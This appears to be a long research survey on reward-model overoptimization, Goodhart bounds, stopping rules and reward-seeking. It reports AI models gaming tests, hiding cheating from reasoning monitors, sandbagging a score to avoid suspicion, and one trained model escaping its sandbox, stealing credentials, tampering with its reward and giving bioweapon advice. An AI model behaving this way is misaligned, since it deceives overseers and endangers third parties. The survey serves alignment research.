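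"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula from data up to a KL divergence of about 6 nats and then confirmed it at 10, which is a good test. Larger proxy reward models had later and higher peaks, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

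Two of their findings limit what a developer can learn from a KL figure. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. A KL penalty also did no more than stopping early would, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They warn that this second result may depend on their settings, and the penalty did more in some later work, such as the tests of SignCert-PO.

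Quality still peaks and then declines when training skips the separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related methods. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Quality rose and then fell as the KL distance from the starting model grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With loose KL limits, the policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

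These curves are reliable only if the gold scorer stays reliable throughout. When policies in the reasoning-judge experiment learned to fool the gold judge as well, its scores kept rising, so a developer plotting them would have seen no peak.

### How far the comparisons can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

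$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}.$$

Their model treats answering a question as choosing from a large pool of possible answers. The true rewards in the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given question with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between answers from the pool, picked without knowing which question will come up. The most that any policy can gain over one that knows nothing about the rewards is

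$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the budget. A policy that ignores the rewards gets an average draw, and moving $K$ nats away from it can raise the average by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The best choice of $t$ gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second uses only the data. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question. The data contain no information about the rest, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the best of the $2pM$, and the largest of $m$ normal draws is on average at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the combined bound when the budget and the data are large. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels do not change the growth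 rate.

They advise setting $K$ near $\ln(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, but it is at most 1, so 300,000 comparisons would support at most about 13 nats. The bound flattens but never falls, because it describes the best possible use of the data. Real reward models do worse because they also give confident scores to answers unlike any in their training data.

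A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The training data had 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 questions, and training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers optimised against each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score. They used both best-of-N and a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty.

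A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, or about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. Curves based on $\sqrt M$ or $M$ fitted much worse, but one based on $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as the first, and each fit used only ten proxies. The larger training sets also covered more questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of wider coverage. No policy was trained with reinforcement learning, where the distances are much larger.

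Under the pure square-root law, raising 300,000 comparisons to 3 million increases the data-limited gain by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 3{,}000{,}000}{\ln 300{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{14.9}{12.6}} \approx 1.09,$$

or about 9%. The fitted curves include the constant $a$, which changes the percentage, and growth with plain $\ln M$ would make it 18%. Either way, ten times as much labelling buys fairly little. In the model, choosing comparisons that bear on the questions users ask raises $p$ and helps exactly as much as collecting more of them, probably at a lower cost.

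### When rare errors are enormous

The bound assumes that rewards are normally distributed, so extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what a KL limit achieves when extreme errors are more common. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as $t$ grows, its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$.

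In that case a policy can reach any average score while staying as close to the original as one likes. It does this by giving the answers that score above some very high $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, which raises the average by about $c$ or more. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and take $c = 10$:

| Errors above | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Rise in average score |
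|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | at least 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | at least 10 |

With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats would allow the average score to rise by only 0.55. No KL limit rules out a policy like the one in the second row, which gets an excellent score even though it answers almost every question exactly as before and its true quality has hardly changed.

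If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe errors that average zero at every level of quality but vary widely for mediocre answers and not at all for very good ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and quality stops improving however hard the developer optimises. They think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

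They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores of ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would need 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by less than 0.03. The later gibberish experiment also suggests that the tails are not heavy. Neither search was exhaustive, and a reward from another source, such as trading profits, could well have heavy tails.

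A developer can rule out this failure by bounding the reward, since a rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot be off by 1,000. Bounding does harm if extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. Bounding also does not stop ordinary reward hacking, because a policy can still get an undeserved 1 on every question.

### Proxies that only work near the starting policy

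A reward usually looks sensible because it tracks the objective on familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this observation. In their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation ($r > 0$) with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under the starting policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

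One example is a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But the policy that maximised average speed parked self-driving cars on the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic fast and left everyone behind them stuck. The correlation broke down once the policy reached situations that human drivers almost never create.

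They prove a lower bound on the true gain. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover term that does not correlate with it. In the worst case, the policy spends all its movement on the leftover, which can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

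Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1$ under the new policy. It rises much faster than KL divergence when the new policy favours outcomes that were very unlikely under the reference policy.

The bound is easy to work out for best-of-N, where $\chi^2 = N^2/(2N-1) - 1$. If a question's scores are normally distributed and correlate with quality at $r = 0.8$, the gains in standard deviations are:

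| Answers | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | True gain if errors are plain noise | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.3 | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 1.66 | none |

The guarantee is strongest at around four to eight answers and disappears by 32, although the proxy's score keeps rising. It disappears sooner under reinforcement learning. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, $\chi^2$ is at least 402, so the proxy would have to rise by 12 standard deviations before the bound could guarantee any improvement.

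Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalise $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence. The evidence for switching is weak for language models. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

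The evidence is stronger for measuring distance by the situations a policy reaches, not just by the actions it chooses in them. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy step by step, but the patient's glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Penalising distance at each step did no better than the starting policy, while penalising change in the situations reached achieved most of the possible improvement. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

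### Why almost every proxy is hackable in theory

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that hardly any useful proxies are safe for their designer however hard they are optimised. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If the set of possible policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

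The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Each reward is then a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. An open set means, roughly, that the policy can adjust each of its probabilities slightly in any direction, as a language model can. Unless two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some such adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

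In one of their examples, a household wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point under the true reward, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot's plan must fix which rooms it cleans, the proxy and the true reward never rank two plans in opposite orders. If the robot can also act at random, they sometimes do. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

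The theorem still applies if the robot is limited to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, because that set still contains an open set. If the robot is instead limited to a finite list of policies, the theorem no longer applies, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to the original statement.

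Skalse and colleagues say that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies the first claim but not the second. It shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse. If the robot starts by cleaning nothing and trains until its proxy score is perfect, it ends up cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which gains the household 2 of a possible 3 points even though the proxy is hackable. The definition also calls a proxy hackable when the wrongly ranked policies differ too little to matter, or when the better policy has a low proxy score and training would never reach it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

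The definition Laidlaw and colleagues use is closer to what a developer needs, because it depends on whether the trained policy ends up worse than the policy it started as. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable under it.

### Choosing a stopping point without a gold reward

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used gold scores to locate the peak. A developer with real users has no gold reward, but does know the usual shape of the curve. Because of that shape, it is better to stop too early than too late when the position of the peak is uncertain. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a policy that stops at half the peak's $d$ (a quarter of its KL divergence) gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that goes on to twice the peak's $d$ keeps only 61%. For best-of-N,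 the figures are 75% and zero.

A few trusted ratings can help locate the peak. Suppose reviewers find that quality has risen by 1.45 at 4 nats and by 1.78 at 16 nats. Dividing each gain by $d$ gives 0.725 and 0.445. Setting these equal to $\alpha - \beta\ln 2$ and $\alpha - \beta\ln 4$ gives $\beta$ of about 0.40 and $\alpha$ of about 1.0, which puts the peak near 20 nats. The estimate is fragile, since a second gain of 1.90 instead of 1.78 would move the peak to 30 nats. It is a reasonable guide to where to collect the next ratings, but not a reason to skip them.

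*EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler rule for platforms that run many training jobs, which ends a job after $k$ consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. If quality is flat and the scores are pure noise, the chance of any given three consecutive drops is about 4%, and of any given two about 17%. The evaluation has to be independent of the reward, because the reward model's own score will usually keep rising, and the score from a second scorer that shares its errors will rise too. Training statistics are no better under DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how well the policy fitted the comparisons and how good its answers were.

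For best-of-N, the best point to stop sampling can differ from question to question. Suppose half of the policy's answers to a maths problem are right. The right answers' scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is usually right, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 is usually wrong, because above a score of 4 the wrong answers outnumber the right ones by about 120 to 1. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes stopping early when the lower-scoring group of answers has the wider spread. When applied only where the two averages differ by at least 1, the rule could still catch 57% of the cases where more sampling may lead to hacking, and the cases where stopping might do harm fell to 0.4%.

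A developer who reaches the stopping point and wants further improvement can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and start another round. If each round follows the same curve and the distances $d$ add up, the formula from Gao and colleagues becomes

$$R(d) = d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k\big)$$

for $k$ equal rounds. Taken literally, four rounds would give four times the peak gain of one. That cannot continue indefinitely, and they say themselves that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. But fresh comparisons cover the answers that the policy now writes, which another 300,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would mostly miss.

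## Watching the training run and what the system learns from it

A policy can find a way to exploit its reward long before training is due to end, and its score rises whether or not its answers are improving. Developers therefore need other measurements during the run. They also need to know what the policy has learned from exploiting the reward, because cheating learned on one task can carry over to others.

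### Warning signs during a run

The most direct sign is a rising score that fresh judgements don't confirm. The Bradley–Terry model helps check this by converting a gap in scores into a predicted preference rate. If the latest checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) scores 1.0 higher than an earlier one on the same questions, raters should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. If they compare 200 pairs and prefer it in only 55%, chance is not a plausible explanation, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Some reward models are overconfident from the start, so a shortfall that grows between checkpoints is more worrying than a constant one. The judgements also have to be independent of the reward, unlike those in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

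A sudden jump in the score can mean that an exploit has taken over. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a particular exploit by 1.05. The exploit takes about 95 updates to go from 1 answer in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and another 95 to reach half of all answers. The average score hardly moves during the first 95 updates and then climbs steeply. A real new skill can produce the same curve, so somebody has to read the answers to tell the two apart, preferably starting with the highest-scoring ones.

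Software can track the length and style of a model's answers. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues investigated, the answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which models learned during training to mention goblins and other creatures. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train newer models, several of which kept bringing up creatures.

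A trait can spread even if the reward ignores it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $w$ the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s, w).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution. Suppose the four ibuprofen answers that scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 start out equally likely, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the top two happen to open with a compliment, the share of answers that open with one rises from 50% to 57.5%, even though the answers weren't rewarded for their compliments.

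*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the trait correlated with that quality but didn't count towards the reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with the reward and less common when the correlation was negative. The paper argues for monitoring untargeted traits throughout training. The equation could also give developers early warning, because they can calculate which traits go with high scores in each batch before those traits become common.

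### Reading what the policy writes

When a policy works as an agent, the record of its actions and reasoning often reveals more than its final answer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could cheat by copying the expected outputs into the program or by editing the tests. A language model judge was very good at catching clear cases of cheating, and hidden extra test cases did little to improve detection.

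Penalising the cheating that a model's reasoning reveals can teach the model to hide it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who measured cheating only by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, had already reported the same effect in a deliberate experiment, in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to cheat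 without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Models also leave things out of their reasoning even when there is no such penalty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases from developers' own reports. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model had earned some of its reward by attending to the grader.

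Another case in the review makes a sudden jump in the score a less reliable warning sign. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A policy that can reason like this can also avoid sudden jumps in its score.

### What exploited rewards teach

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reported that models that discovered ways to cheat on coding tasks, where the reward was checkable, went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied the same effect outside Anthropic's production training and released their models and data. They found low rates of misbehaviour with fairly wide error bars, which made it hard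 to tell whether a proposed countermeasure worked.

That countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut is then not disobeying, so it is less likely to learn that disobedience is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

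*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by changing what the model believed before reinforcement learning. The researchers finetuned it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it with a checkable reward on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The invented documents did not prevent wider misalignment.

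Cheating can spread to new tasks without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models were trained to imitate examples of cheating that did little harm, with no learned or checkable reward. They then cheated more on tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight.

The largest experiment is *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), in which Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible proxy for a real training run in which no one makes a serious effort to prevent cheating. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the tasks as automatically graded, so the rewards were mostly checkable.

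The researchers tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations of recent security incidents. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to the website Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site anyway, after confirming that the site appeared to be real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The model it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

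However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but that the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to earn reward beyond the current task.

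The comparison with the starting model makes cheating a plausible cause, and they claim no more than that. The comparison alone can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a lot of additional reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a run of the same length on repaired versions of the 80 environments.

It is surprising that Hacker-Opus misbehaved only on graded tasks, because a well-known experiment had the opposite result. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, even giving dangerous advice to a bored user. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Hacker-Opus may likewise have learned to treat cheating as part of passing a test, which would not require it to become malicious elsewhere. This is speculation,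 but it follows the same logic as inoculation prompting.

Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, while goal-seeking mostly doesn't. Opening answers like clickbait is a reflex. The model does it without planning and keeps doing it after the user has objected many times. It probably learned the habit from raters who liked it. Breaking into a website for an answer key is goal-seeking, because it takes a plan that makes sense only if the key is worth something.

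OpenAI co-founder John Schulman instead distinguishes between types of grader. In Astral Codex Ten's reading, he thinks that policies can hack automatic graders but can only flatter or massage graders that apply a rubric, and that models correctly see human users as more like the second kind. If he is right, training on learned rewards mostly produces subtler faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge had an obvious fault, since it refused to write an essay and praised its own refusal.

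### How often released models cheat

Developers try to remove these habits before release, with very different results. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

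Even the low rates add up when an agent has many chances to cheat. Over 20 independent opportunities in a day, an agent with a 4.1% rate has a 57% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent with a 0.8% rate has a 15% chance. OpenAI's models took the first four places, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

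Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable, because some tasks lead to much more cheating than others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip a verification step or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with how the models were trained after pretraining. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity tests.

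Asking a model not to cheat may have very little effect. MIRI reproduces figures from a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. Some of these differences may be chance, but the model cheated in most attempts with every prompt.

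A low rate of cheating is reassuring about the model's behaviour in the tests, but it could have two explanations. The model may aim to do the task properly, or it may avoid cheating only because it has inferred that the test's grader penalises it.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a method to tell these apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI's summary of the work gives a reward model in training, a grader in a test and a monitor after release as examples of graders. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that cares about the intended objective, so training has no difference in behaviour to penalise.

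The experiment changes a model's beliefs by finetuning two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies choose the grader's preferred option, a general liking for one option can't explain the result. Nor can the copies have inferred that users want whatever the grader rewards, because the documents contradict this.

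They measure the effect as a difference in log-odds. If $R_1$ is how often a copy chooses an option that it believes the grader prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the other copy chooses the same option when it believes the grader opposes it, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

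They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader for checkable rewards.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
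|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the column where the grader rewards finishing, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents, so the leadership's wishes had little effect. When the documents instead described the grader as rewarding honesty and the leadership as preferring finishing, the checkpoint became honest. In tests with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training. The results of comparisons between other authorities changed little.

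Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. A policy that can exploit a checkable reward may therefore learn to look for what is being graded, as well as learning particular tricks.

One replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's training was probably far lighter than o3's. Still, the result suggests that some training with checkable rewards does not increase a model's focus on its grader.

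### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for breaking down a change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy.

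Suppose, as a simplification, that a policy can earn the same reward on a task either with a habit that works only on that type of task or with a general strategy that works on all types. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. Training on any task strengthens the general strategy, while training strengthens a habit only on its own type of task. If there are $m$ equally common types of task and the whole run multiplies the general strategy's weight by $e^8$, it multiplies each habit's weight by $e^{8/m}$.

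With one type of task, the habit stays 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. With two types, it is only about 18 times as likely, and with ten the general strategy is slightly more likely. *Physics of RL*, which reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, found that reward-seeking could dominate even if it was very unlikely at first, as long as training was diverse enough.

The effect I calculated would be weaker in a real network, because practice at a general strategy on one task rarely transfers perfectly to another. The argument also applies to other general strategies, such as doing what the user wants, which earns just as much as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards it. Variety should therefore be harmless if the graders are sound. It should be most dangerous if many of them have exploitable errors, so adding a hundred badly checked environments may be worse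 than adding none.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people who expect trained systems to pursue reward misunderstand what reward does. In the usual policy update,

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

the advantage $A$ sets how strongly training reinforces the answer $y$. The policy never has to see this number or have any concept of it. Whatever computations produced the answer become stronger, and in a good ibuprofen answer those may concern kidneys and blood pressure. Højmark and colleagues accept this point, and for that reason they don't count a high reward as evidence of reward-seeking.

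A system's own habits can also keep it from finding a larger reward. If a program in a boat-racing game happens to circle a lagoon early in training and collects points there, training strengthens the circling. The boat never reaches the finish line, so training can't reinforce finishing, however many points it would bring. Likewise, training can't reinforce reward tampering in a policy that never tries it.

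Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems built like brains might behave, separates the reward from the values a system learns from it. In his account, the system evaluates plans with a learned value function, which assigns value to whatever seemed responsible for past rewards. Somebody who has never taken heroin may believe it would feel wonderful and still not want it, because they judge the plan by their present values. A system might likewise understand that tampering would bring a high reward and reject the idea. But it could also come to value the reward itself, because a rise in reward was one of the things that reliably accompanied success.

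The opposing argument starts from a system that plans to maximise the reward it will receive. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2019 that such a system has an incentive to alter its reward function or the information that feeds into it. They also described a design that removes the incentive to alter the reward function. The system evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, so a plan to rewrite that function scores well only if it leads to good results by the current standard. Byrnes's value function would offer similar protection if it had learned to value the right things.

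Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced planner would probably tamper with its reward even if it began unsure what the reward depended on. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it on as reward. Everything the system has experienced fits equally well with the theory that the reward follows the display and the theory that it follows whatever the camera sees. The system could find out which is right by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera.

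Whether the test is worth trying depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per task, and using the card earns 1 if the camera theory is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a single task, using the card has a higher expected reward only if the system is more than 80% sure of the camera theory. If 1,000 more tasks follow, a successful test gains 0.2 on each, so the test is worth trying even at 0.4% confidence.

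Turner could accept all of this and still deny that training produces such a planner, which is the claim the recent experiments mainly test. The clickbait openings fit his account well, because a system pursuing approval would drop them when the user objected. The Olmo result and the weak effect in the early o3 checkpoint also fit. The late checkpoint's behaviour is hard to explain unless it somehow represents what the grader rewards, since the researchers changed only its beliefs and its behaviour followed the grader both times. Turner is right that reward doesn't automatically become a system's goal, but something close to it evidently can.

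Hacker-Opus is most like the system that Everitt and Cohen describe in its willingness to tamper with its own reward function. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that models often learned to exploit flaws in four training games, one of which involved reward tampering. But the argument from long-term planning doesn't apply directly to Hacker-Opus, because the model showed no interest in reward beyond the current task. Byrnes's account fits this case better. Training may have taught the model to value satisfying a grader, which wouldn't affect its behavior when no grader is in sight.

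Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. In Redwood's *The behavioral selection model*, a motivation spreads if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Such an agent could come to care about the tests, the reward model's score, the user's wishes or some mixture of these, and high rewards alone would not show which.

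Most of this evidence comes from checkable rewards. For learned ones, Højmark and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), who used invented documents to teach a model what reward models score highly and found that it began to behave accordingly. A developer could extend the contrastive test with documents saying that a reward model gives higher scores to confident answers about ibuprofen, while patients want to hear about the kidneys. The second copy's documents would swap the two preferences. Running the test on checkpoints from before and after training would show whether optimising against the learned reward had made the policy more inclined to give the answers the reward model scores highly over those patients want.
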